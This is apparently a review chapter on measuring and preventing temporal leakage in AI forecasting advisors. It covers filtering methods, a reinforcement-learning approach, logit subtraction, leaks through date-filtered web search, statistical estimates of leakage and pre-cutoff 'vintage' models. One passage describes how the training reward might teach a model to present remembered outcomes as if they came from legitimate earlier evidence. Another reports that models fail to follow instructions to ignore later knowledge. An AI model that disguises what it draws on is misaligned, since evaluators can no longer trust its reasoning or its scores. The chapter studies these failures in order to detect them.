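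One study compared TimeSPEC with simpler methods on 1,942 questions whose answers three models could have read in training. With date-filtered search but without TimeSPEC's checks, leakage was 13.1% for Qwen3.5-35B, 8.9% for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. TimeSPEC cut these figures to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%. Accuracy fell slightly, with Brier scores rising by between 0.003 and 0.015.

The loss in performance varied more on three specialised tasks, all run with Qwen3.5-35B. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better, with leakage in brackets.

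| Task | Date instruction only | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Predicting basketball players' salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
| Predicting US Supreme Court decisions | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Removing later claims lowered the score only slightly for court decisions, because these depend largely on precedent that was available beforehand. It lowered the score sharply for share returns in early 2020, which depended on a pandemic that nobody foresaw in December 2019. Zhang and colleagues regard the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic.

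That reading is too generous, because a random ranking would score about 0.5 on average and 12.2% of the measured influence still came from late claims. The closed final step keeps unchecked claims out of the prompt, but the model that assesses the remaining claims has the same weights as before, and they still contain information about the pandemic. The paper's limitations section describes the memory as blocked rather than removed.

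Even a perfect date check would miss leakage in the model's choice of facts. Every claim in a memo on Cuba could have been public by 16 October 1962, and the model could still have picked the ones that historians later found important.

### Training a model to stay within the date

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model not to produce late claims, rather than filtering its reasoning afterwards. Zhang and Stadie argue that erasing knowledge is the wrong goal, because the same fact may be legitimate evidence for one as-of date and forbidden for another. They use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes it more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

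For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a list of dated evidence, and a checker counts the "late claims", those from after the as-of date. If any answer in the group contains a late claim, the whole group is scored on leakage alone. Accuracy counts only when no answer contains one. Under leakage scoring, an answer with *n* late claims receives exp(−0.5*n*), which is 1 for no late claims, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of containing a late claim, a group of eight has none with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The model therefore has to learn to avoid late claims before it can be rewarded much for accuracy.

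They trained two Qwen models on versions of the same three tasks. With only a date instruction, between 2.1% and 12.7% of claims used information from after the date. After training, between 0.6% and 3.7% did. Accuracy rose in five of the six combinations of model and task, and fell from 0.690 to 0.630 in the sixth, on the shares task. They also ran TimeSPEC for comparison. It had less leakage than training in five of the six combinations, and each method was more accurate in three.

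Higher accuracy with fewer visible leaks is hard to interpret because of how the reward works. Once all the answers in a group are clean, the reward is higher for those closest to the known outcome. An answer that relies on a remembered result but supports it with facts from before the as-of date would score very well. TEMPO could therefore be teaching the behavior that *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found in reasoning models, which had cleaner reasoning but larger gaps.

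The share results give some reason to suspect this. Models without the further training scored 0.476 and 0.497, no better than chance, on shares from a period after their original training. Models with the further training scored 0.625 and 0.630 on returns from the start of the pandemic. Zhang and Stadie take this as confirmation that the models were genuinely predicting from valid information. But the comparison uses different models and different periods, and the further training examples for this task came from July 2020 onwards, after the test period. A better check would test each model before and after the further training, using questions that neither version could have read about.

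### Subtracting the memory

In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li and colleagues intervene while the model is choosing its words, by adjusting the scores it gives to the candidates for each word. They run the model twice at each step, once with the financial data it is supposed to use, and once with only the company, the date and an instruction to recall what happened. They find the second instruction by automated search, keeping the wording that best brings out remembered price movements from 2005 to 2015. The two sets of scores are then combined:

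adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

Suppose "buy" scores 3 and "sell" scores 2 with the data, but 4 and 1 from memory alone. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 for "buy" and 3 for "sell", which reverses the decision. The strength of the adjustment, α, varies with the company and date. It rises when the model is more confident about a company on that date than it usually is, because a steady belief that Nvidia is a good business is not a memory of a particular outcome.

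The correction can greatly reduce past returns. Trading Nvidia shares with an initial $100,000, Qwen2.5-14B ended the period from 2010 to 2020 with $1,089,000 without the correction and $237,000 with it. In 2025, after the model's training, it ended with $128,000 either way. The 2025 result confirms that the correction switches off after the training cutoff, when α is usually zero, but it doesn't show that the correction removes only memory when it is on.

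Some legitimate ability seems to be lost too. Across five models, the average change on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming ranged from a gain of 2.2 percentage points to a loss of 4.3. The largest single loss was 21.3 points, on school mathematics problems.

The method made past tests somewhat more informative about the future. Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by risk-adjusted returns in 2010–2020 and again in 2025. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.779 to 0.846 with the method. It fell to 0.482 with a stronger instruction to ignore the future, and to 0.547 when company names were hidden. The sample is small, and Li and colleagues describe the removal of memory as only partial.

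Merchant and Levy use a similar method with two small helper models, one trained on material to forget and the other on material to retain. The difference between the helpers' scores is used to steer the large model away from the unwanted knowledge. This greatly reduced a model's recall of past company mergers with little loss elsewhere, but it doesn't change the large model's weights. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes an attempt to remove outcome information from the internal features that a classifier takes from a model, but a small amount remained at every setting tested.

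Subtraction would be harder to use on a crisis. A model asked to recall Cuba in October 1962 would recall earlier facts about Khrushchev and Berlin as well as how the crisis ended, and subtracting all of it would remove knowledge that Kennedy's advisers had. Li and colleagues can compare many dates for one company to separate general beliefs from remembered outcomes, but a single crisis doesn't have a comparable series of dates. Their method also requires access to the model's scores for candidate words, and they tested it only on fairly small models.

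### How search brings the future back

Most of these methods target what the model remembers, but an advisor with web access may also be able to look up the answer. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* has the best measurements of how often this happens. The researchers collected about 100 pages per question from Google and DuckDuckGo, with each engine's date filter set to the day the question opened. Another model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

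| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model's ratings matched human ones exactly about three-quarters of the time, so the percentages are approximate. The effect on forecasts was large. On 93 questions from 2025 where at least one page revealed the answer, a model whose training ended earlier had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major clues or the answer itself.

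The study describes four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

- Publishers update old pages. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Websites add new links to old articles. Beside a 2016 article on North Korea was a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.
- Some pages carry the wrong date. One gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
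- An omission can reveal the answer. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran up to 2025 contained no war, which settles whether there was one by 2024.

Pages were more likely to contain later information when the as-of date was older. The share was about 46% for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for 2025, presumably because publishers had had more time to change the pages.

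Retrieval can leak information that the model could not have learned in training. Zhang and colleagues also ran date-filtered search on 827 questions that resolved after all three models' cutoffs, and measured leakage of 17% to 19%. TimeSPEC reduced this to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

Another defence is to have a model inspect each search result before the advisor reads it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that filtering by date is not enough, because a Yahoo Finance page can keep its old date while its price table runs to the present. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 audited results still contained a later fact after passing such a content filter. If leaks were spread evenly, an advisor that read 100 results would have about a 75% chance of meeting at least one, though many leaks would be irrelevant to its question.

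Filtering also doesn't remove hindsight from the order of the results, as in the search for "wuhan". Paleka and colleagues suggest addressing this with a simple word-matching search or an older ranking model, though these give worse results.

A date filter is useless for October 1962 because the web did not exist then. Documents from the time went online decades later, often with an introduction that explains how the crisis ended. An advisor tested on this crisis would have to work without web access, using a fixed set of documents that someone had checked for later additions.

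## How much of a historical score is leakage, and can it be subtracted?

If a model can't be made to forget an outcome, an evaluator might still be able to measure how much that memory adds to its score and correct for it. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie work out when this is possible. They divide a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has on questions close to its training cutoff. It arises because the training text covers recent years more densely and the model's knowledge goes stale after the cutoff.

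Recency and leakage are easy to confuse because both depend on the training cutoff. A model with no leakage would score better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones if its knowledge went stale, but the usual check for leakage counts that gap as a sign of memory. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, still relies on this reasoning when it attributes the stronger results of models with recent cutoffs to what they saw in training.

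Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this by running the check on five leading models, using questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The models could not have memorised the answers, because each question had resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff. They measured how far each model's Brier score beat the human crowd's, then compared the older half of its questions with the newer half. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorised answers.

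The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed, apparently because its late cutoff left only about five months of questions. When the researchers limited the comparison to those months for all five models, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of the gap had depended mainly on the length of the period the questions covered. Changes in the questions or the crowd may explain part of the original gaps, but memory can't explain them unless the documented cutoffs are wrong.

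### Why more questions don't help

Let *m* be a model's average Brier score on questions that resolved before its cutoff, and *m*₀ the score it would have had on them without leakage, which Zhang and Stadie call its honest score. The inflation is

B = m₀ − m.

A backtest measures *m* but not *m*₀. If leakage never makes the average score worse, *m*₀ is at least *m*, and no Brier score can exceed 1. So B is between 0 and 1 − *m*. Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in that range is consistent with the same test results, including those from after the cutoff.

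Suppose a model averages 0.10 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. Without leakage, it may have scored 0.20 throughout, in which case leakage improved its earlier score by 0.10. Or it may have legitimately known more about the earlier period, and leakage had no effect. Both explanations predict the same forecasts and scores, so another million questions would make both averages more precise without favouring either explanation. If we assume that a model without leakage would do no worse than someone who always answers 0.5, and so scores 0.25, the effect of leakage must be between 0 and 0.15, but that range still includes no leakage at all.

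The theorem also means that similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a test is clean. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each of the four Claude models, the average Brier scores before and after the cutoff differed by at most about 0.03, and they conclude that there is no sharp "memorization cliff". But the older questions may have been harder, and memory may have made up the difference. They also attribute the models' relatively good scores on heavily traded older questions to memory of prominent events. But Qwen2.5-32B shows the same pattern, even though they say all the questions resolved after its training.

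Lopez-Lira and colleagues had already argued that no one can tell from past scores what a model would have forecast without later data. Zhang and Stadie's result is more hopeful because it also shows what outside information would make leakage measurable.

### Why a faint memory is enough

They start with a simple model of how leakage changes a forecast. Let *p* be the honest forecast and *y* the outcome (1 or 0). Leaked information moves the forecast some share *w* of the way from *p* to *y*, so the model answers

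(1 − w)p + wy.

The error of this answer is (1 − *w*)(*p* − *y*). Write *b*₀ for the honest Brier score, (*p* − *y*)². The leaked score is then (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the inflation on that question is

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w × (2 − w).

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3, the event happens, and leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, so *w* is 0.5. The forecast becomes 0.65, and its Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.35² = 0.1225, an improvement of 0.3675. Full memorisation would have improved the score by 0.49, so a *w* of 0.5 gives 75% of that improvement, and a *w* of 0.3 gives 51%. Because the Brier score squares the error, the first part of the move towards the outcome improves the score most.

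The other factor, *b*₀, limits the possible gain. If the honest forecast was 0.95 and the event happened, perfect recall can improve the score by only 0.0025. Leakage is therefore large only where the outcome was surprising and the model had learned it, which an average contamination rate can hide.

The formula assumes that leaked information never moves a forecast away from the outcome. This can be false, for instance if a model was trained on confident but mistaken predictions published after the as-of date. The disproportionate benefit of partial memory is specific to the Brier score. On a task marked right or wrong, where a model without leaked information would succeed with probability *p*₀, the inflation is *w*(1 − *p*₀), so half the memory brings half the benefit.

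### Two ways to estimate leakage

One way to estimate leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. Its legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move past the cutoff, but its memory of outcomes stops there. If the average Brier score is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.20 just after, the estimated leakage is 0.05. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, requires an accurate cutoff date, enough questions on both sides, and no other abrupt change at that date, such as a new mix of questions.

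The jump measures leakage only at the cutoff, and may underestimate it even there. Little had been written by the cutoff about events that ended just before it, and some outcomes just after it were already nearly certain. To estimate leakage on older questions, an evaluator has to extend the leakage-free curve backwards from the data after the cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with programming problems, the implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve and the period they chose.

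The alternative, which economists call difference-in-differences, is to compare the suspect model's change in score with that of a clean control, a model never exposed to the outcomes. Suppose the suspect's average Brier score rises from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The control's rise of 0.03 must come from recency or from harder questions. Subtracting it from the suspect's rise of 0.08 gives an estimate of 0.05 for B. Adding B to the suspect's pre-cutoff score of 0.12 gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.17.

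The control doesn't have to be as good as the suspect, because the calculation uses only changes in their scores. But a question's date has to affect the honest performance of both models equally. If the control is a weak model that knows little about any period, its score falls little as questions get newer, and the suspect's legitimate decline looks like leakage. Nobody can fully check this condition, because it involves the suspect's honest scores before the cutoff, which the evaluator can't see. The adjustment also applies only to the average over a set of questions, since correcting a single forecast would require knowing *b*₀ and *w* for that question.

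Asking the same question in several wordings can detect leakage but can't measure it. The evaluator averages the answers and checks whether the forecasts are too cautious, with events happening more often than the high forecasts imply and less often than the low ones do. This pattern appears when memory moves forecasts only part of the way to the outcome. Under the simple model above, its strength is proportional to *w*(1 − *w*), which is 0.09 both when *w* is 0.1 and when it is 0.9. At *w* = 1 it is zero, so a model that has fully memorized how the missile crisis ended would pass. Ordinary overconfidence also hides the pattern unless the evaluator corrects for it first, and in a trial on real forecasts the result depended on which correction Zhang and Stadie used.

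### Planting leakage on purpose

Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on leakage they created themselves, so that its true size was known. They further trained two copies of an open Qwen model on about 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text, mixed with artificial news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The articles stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other, so the second copy gained the same background knowledge without the answers. For each question, they chose at random whether an article appeared 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

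The clean copy beat the original model by 0.036 in Brier score, which shows that the background knowledge helped. The leaked copy did no better than the clean copy on questions without articles, but its advantage was about 0.01 after one article, about 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64. The effect also grew with repetition in Hubble, a set of models that other researchers trained from scratch on text with test questions inserted. Zhang and Stadie calculate that accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point when a question appeared once, 21 points when it appeared 16 times and 40 points when it appeared 256 times.

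The formula predicted the leaked copy's advantage fairly well. Among questions with 64 articles, that advantage was 0.010 on the fifth where the clean copy had the smallest errors and 0.128 on the fifth where it had the largest. The formula overestimated the advantage on the latter fifth. The share *w* was about 0.5 on the easier questions but only 0.16 on that fifth, so the leaked articles moved the forecasts less when the outcome was unexpected.

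This is weaker evidence that leakage concentrates on surprises than it first appears. Questions on which the clean copy did badly by chance end up in the hardest group, which exaggerates the leaked copy's advantage there. When the researchers instead grouped questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the leaked copy's advantage after 64 articles was 0.068 in each of the two less uncertain thirds and 0.053 in the most uncertain. Uncertainty beforehand is not the same as surprise, but one would still expect the advantage to rise somewhat with uncertainty if leakage concentrated on surprises.

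The twins also show why subtracting a jump can be a mistake. The jump method found the planted leakage at the right date, with a jump of 0.052 in the leaked copy and 0.012 in the clean one. But comparing the copies question by question showed that the actual average benefit was only 0.024, so subtracting the full jump would have made the correction about twice as large as it should have been. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the leaked copy more inclined to answer "no" to questions in general. This did little harm before the cutoff but more afterwards, when "yes" was the right answer more often.

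### What the methods find in deployed models

Zhang and Stadie first tried the jump method on programming contests, where earlier work had documented contamination. After adjusting for the problems getting harder, they found a jump in the share of problems solved at each model's own cutoff, of 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested.

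The results for forecasting are less clear. The table shows the estimated jump in Brier score at each model's cutoff. A positive number suggests leakage.

| Model | Comparison | Jump | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Archived forecasts by earlier GPT models | +0.078 | 0.057 to 0.124 |
| GPT-5.4 | Archived forecasts by earlier OpenAI models | +0.037 | −0.015 to 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5 | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 |
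| Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 |
| GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 |

The only significant jump is for GPT-5.5, at its December 2025 cutoff. It comes from the comparison with earlier GPT models, which is the better of the two because those models submitted their forecasts before the events and can't have known the outcomes. The other comparison uses MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have cutoffs in January 2026. They may have memorised the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, so subtracting their scores could hide some of its leakage.

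This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 remembered some outcomes from late 2025, though it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The method also gives some false alarms, including a significant jump of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 had no cutoff. The largest false jump across all such checks was 0.048, still below the lower end of GPT-5.5's interval. As with the twins, the 0.078 may include side effects as well as the benefit of memory, so it shouldn't be subtracted from GPT-5.5's score.

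Zhang and Stadie also used GPT-5 as a control for five other models, including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All five had done better on older questions, by 0.006 to 0.060, but none showed significant positive leakage after the adjustment. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised Qwen3.5's estimated leakage from 0.020 to 0.055, as expected with a poorly matched control.

These null results do not show that the models are free of leakage. The smallest leakage the tests could reliably detect was between 0.046 and 0.111, depending on the model and method. In the twin experiment, sixteen articles stating the outcome gave an advantage of only about 0.04, so the tests could easily have missed leakage of that size. The result for Qwen3.5 is also uncertain because it comes from comparing questions from before and after July 2025, and the developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026.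 The model may have memorised outcomes from both periods, and equal leakage in both would cancel out in the comparison.

### What this does to the 52% figure

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues found that telling models to ignore later knowledge left 52% of the performance gap between old and new questions. An unknown amount of that gap is due to recency, so by the theorem, 52% can't be read as the share of leakage that remains after the instruction.

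The study's comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 gives a better answer because GPT-5.1, whose cutoff came before all the questions, in effect serves as a clean control. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.094 (from 0.136 to 0.23) between the questions from late 2024 and the later ones, while GPT-5.1's rose by 0.006 (from 0.204 to 0.21). Subtracting the second rise from the first gives a difference-in-differences estimate of about 0.088 for DeepSeek's leakage. Adding this to DeepSeek's score on the 2024 questions gives an adjusted score of about 0.224.

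DeepSeek's training data also included several more months of news than GPT-5.1's, a difference Zhang and Stadie would count partly as recency. But the models had been told to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, so any benefit from that news would also mean the instruction wasn't followed. The study also reports that each model's score worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Together, these results make it very likely that the instruction failed.

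The 52% figure is still not a reliable measurement. The comparison covers two models from different companies and one quarter of questions, while the 52% is an average over nine models. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the comparison, and nobody has checked whether recency affects the two models equally. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as both December 2024 and January 2025.

### Cuba and 2008

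According to the formula, leakage should be worst for famous crises, because writers have covered them exhaustively and their outcomes surprised many people. Suppose an advisor gives a probability of 0.7 that the Soviet Union will remove its missiles from Cuba by the end of 1962, for a Brier score of 0.09. The advisor could have reached 0.7 without remembering the outcome, or its forecast could have been 0.4 before memory moved it halfway to the outcome. In the second case, it would have scored 0.36 without the memory.

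Suppose the as-of date is 1 September 2008 and the question is whether the investment bank Lehman Brothers will file for bankruptcy by the end of the month, as it did on 15 September. A forecast of 5%, made without knowledge of the outcome, would score 0.9025. If memory moved that forecast only 30% of the way towards 100%, it would rise to 33.5% and score about 0.44. To a grader this would look like a remarkably early warning from an advisor that was still properly uncertain, but 28.5 of the 33.5 percentage points would be leakage.

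Neither way of estimating leakage can be applied directly to such a case. The jump method measures memory of events close to the cutoff, which for a strong current model means events of 2025 or 2026. The result doesn't carry over to an event six decades older that appears in far more of the training text. An evaluator would have to extend the honest curve back to 1962 from the few months after the cutoff. The same exercise on programming problems gave unusable answers over only a couple of years.

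A clean control for 1962 would be a model trained only on text from before the crisis. Its legitimate knowledge would be freshest in 1962 and nearly useless for questions about 2026, whereas a current model's is freshest in 2026. Recency would therefore affect the two models in opposite ways, but the difference-in-differences calculation requires it to affect them equally. It is also impossible to remove sixty years of text from a released model to see how it would have answered without that text. Zhang and Stadie reject retraining a clean reference model for a similar reason, since a model old enough to be clean is too outdated to stand in for the one under test.

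The same difficulty appears with much more recent history. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, where guessing would score 50%. Models that could not have known most or all of the answers still reached up to 64%, apparently from general associations with dates and periods. Seven ordinary models, whose training covered most or all of the period, reached 66% to 83%. Six of them clearly beat a control made up of yearly models, each answering only about quarters after its training ended.

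This is evidence of memory, but the control models have only about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and most of the ordinary ones are larger. When the researchers instead compared the ordinary models with a small model from the control family trained through 2024, none of the ordinary models' leads remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Size may therefore account for part of the original difference. The researchers also tested whether memory improved estimates of current economic growth from central-bank documents. The ordinary models' errors ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than the control's, but with 50 quarters of data the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more.

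A set of famous crises would offer fewer cases than that, and the clean model would be further behind the model being tested. If a model trained on text up to September 1962 did worse on Cuba than a current one, the difference could come from the current model's memory, its greater ability, or the political science written since. For 1962, a clean model would be more useful as the advisor being tested than for correcting another model's score.

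## Can a model be built that has never read about the crisis?

The surest way to keep a model from knowing how a crisis ended is to train it only on text written before the crisis. Researchers call such models "time-sliced" or "point-in-time", or "vintage" when the text ends in the distant past.

Owain Evans set out the idea in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. He would use such models mainly to test forecasting methods. For example, he would take a model trained only on text up to 2019 and ask it about the next five years. This would test whether it predicted a pandemic, and how well it predicted the following months once evidence started to arrive, which human forecasters often got wrong. A crisis advisor similarly has to predict what will happen next as evidence arrives.

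The obstacles are data and money. Evans says, using figures from around 2024, that a leading model might need 50 trillion words and cost more than $200 million to train. He is not very worried about the data, because much of the best material, such as scientific papers, encyclopedias and statistics, survives for 1990, 1950 and even 1900. The mass of casual writing found on sites like Reddit is missing, but forecasting may not need it. A second model could make up the volume by paraphrasing and rearranging genuine documents. A current model might add later knowledge, so Evans suggests first training a weak model on text free of such knowledge and having it write the extra material for a stronger one. This would give the stronger model more wordings of each fact but no new facts.

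A developer could save money by training one model in date order on text up to 2021 and then copying it. One copy would get further training on the same text, and the other would be trained on text from 2022–2024. The developer would pay for the shared training only once, though Evans warns that the resulting models might be slightly worse.

### The models that exist

Most of the historical models are recent. The largest well-documented one is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026), and a team of economic historians built Ranke-4B. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model. For recent decades, there are several series with one model per year, mostly built for finance. They include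 ChronoGPT, from *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), and PIT-4B, from Malamud and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters, Classical Chinese | about 1840 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several dates, 1913–1946 |
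| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | 1930 |
| StoriesLM | 110 million | American newspapers | several dates, 1900–1963 |
| ChronoGPT (chat version) | 1.55 billion | dated open text | each year, 1999–2024 |
| TimeMachineGPT | about 124 million | Wikipedia revisions and news | twelve dates, 2011–2022 |
| PIT-4B | 4.2 billion | 1 trillion tokens, web text | each year, 2013–2024 |

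PIT-4B shows that Evans's saving works. Malamud and colleagues fed the model web text in date order and kept a copy at the end of each year. (The abstract of an earlier version calls the copies monthly, but the full paper describes yearly ones.) Training took about 28,000 hours of processor time, or roughly $84,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a successor to talkie, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. They do not appear to have released it by early December. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

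### Checking the cutoff

A developer's statement that the text ends in 1930 is only a statement of intent, so researchers also test the finished model. One method measures how surprising the model finds descriptions of dated events. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and the score is

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes.

If a model gives a 20-byte phrase a chance of one in a million, its surprise is about 20 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. It rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested historical models in the same way on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. Each historical model's surprise began to rise around its cutoff, while an ordinary Llama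 model's stayed roughly flat.

This is good evidence that the models were trained on much less text about later events, but an average can't reveal a few stray documents. Liu ran this test on Lüshi-1840, whose training text was known to include at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Measured against a modern model, Lüshi-1840's surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, which looks like a clean cutoff. None of Liu's tests exposed the late material. The rise was also gradual and began before 1840, because the court chronicles that made up much of the training text stopped in 1820. The curve therefore reflects which sources were in the training text, and doesn't identify a single year in which the model's knowledge ends.

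The other method is to ask the model directly. Luo and colleagues turned their events into questions, removed those that gave away the year, and kept the 1,744 that a current Gemini model could answer. Gemini then marked the historical models' answers. To meet the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and add correct information of its own. The relaxed standard dropped the requirement to give the right year.

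| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict (relaxed) | Events after the cutoff, strict (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM, best strict version | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |

The low figures on the right are only weak evidence against leakage, because TypewriterLM failed the strict test on 94% of the events that its training text could legitimately have covered, and would probably fail on most leaked events too. As models improve, they will also get better at recalling whatever has leaked. An evaluator preparing a test on Cuba should question the model about Cuba in many ways and search the training text for later accounts.

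### How later knowledge gets in

When asked who was president in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists several New Deal laws, although its training text was supposed to end two years before his election. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the documents for anachronistic phrases, but the filter missed some.

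Old books are often available only in later editions, whose introductions and footnotes describe what happened next. Library catalogues may also date a journal volume by the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a work from before 1913. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this error. Liu's first attempt at a corpus dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557.

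Scanning errors also weaken models trained on old text. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, for the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software, built on AI models that read images, makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

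A model trained only on text from before the crisis can still pick up later knowledge or habits during fine-tuning, the further training that teaches it to answer questions rather than just continue text. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem at first by using questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones it preferred, which raised the average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations it had held with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller talkie wrote in the list format of web articles after this process.

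The lists are harmless, but the same process could distort a test on Cuba. Suppose a modern judge rates the advisor's practice memos about military standoffs. Because the judge has read sixty years of praise for Kennedy's restraint, it may give higher ratings to memos that warn of escalation. The advisor would learn that preference without seeing any facts from after 1962, and neither surprise scores nor recall questions would detect it.

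Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which every word of a training answer had to appear in a passage from before 1913 or on a short list of common grammatical words. Claude wrote questions to match the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. A copy of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote questions for about 288,000 more answers. This method keeps modern opinion out of the answers, but passages copied from old books seem unlikely to teach a model to compare a blockade with an air strike.

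### How much ability is lost

To measure how much training on old text hurts performance, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing as talkie, but on modern web text. The modern model did better on average. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic. Poor scanning of the old text probably explains part of the remaining difference.

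Talkie compares less well with other models. Luo and colleagues found that it scored 49.8% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday scene. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of the parameters, scored 48.8%. Talkie's low score is partly due to the test's modern English. When the researchers selected timeless scenes and rewrote them in older prose, talkie scored 52.3% and GPT-2 XL 41.2%, while Qwen3-4B, a much more recent model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

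Malamud and colleagues' results give mixed support to their claim that a clean cutoff reduces performance very little if developers use enough data. On seven standard tests, PIT-4B averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of similar size and 58.5% for the Gemma 3 model with a quarter of the parameters. It came close to the larger Gemma model on everyday common sense, but scored 54.4% to that model's 81.8% on easy school science questions. The fine-tuned version averaged 31.3% on a test of following simple instructions, such as length limits and required words. PIT-4B can also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or around 1,500 words, so Kennedy's file would not fit.

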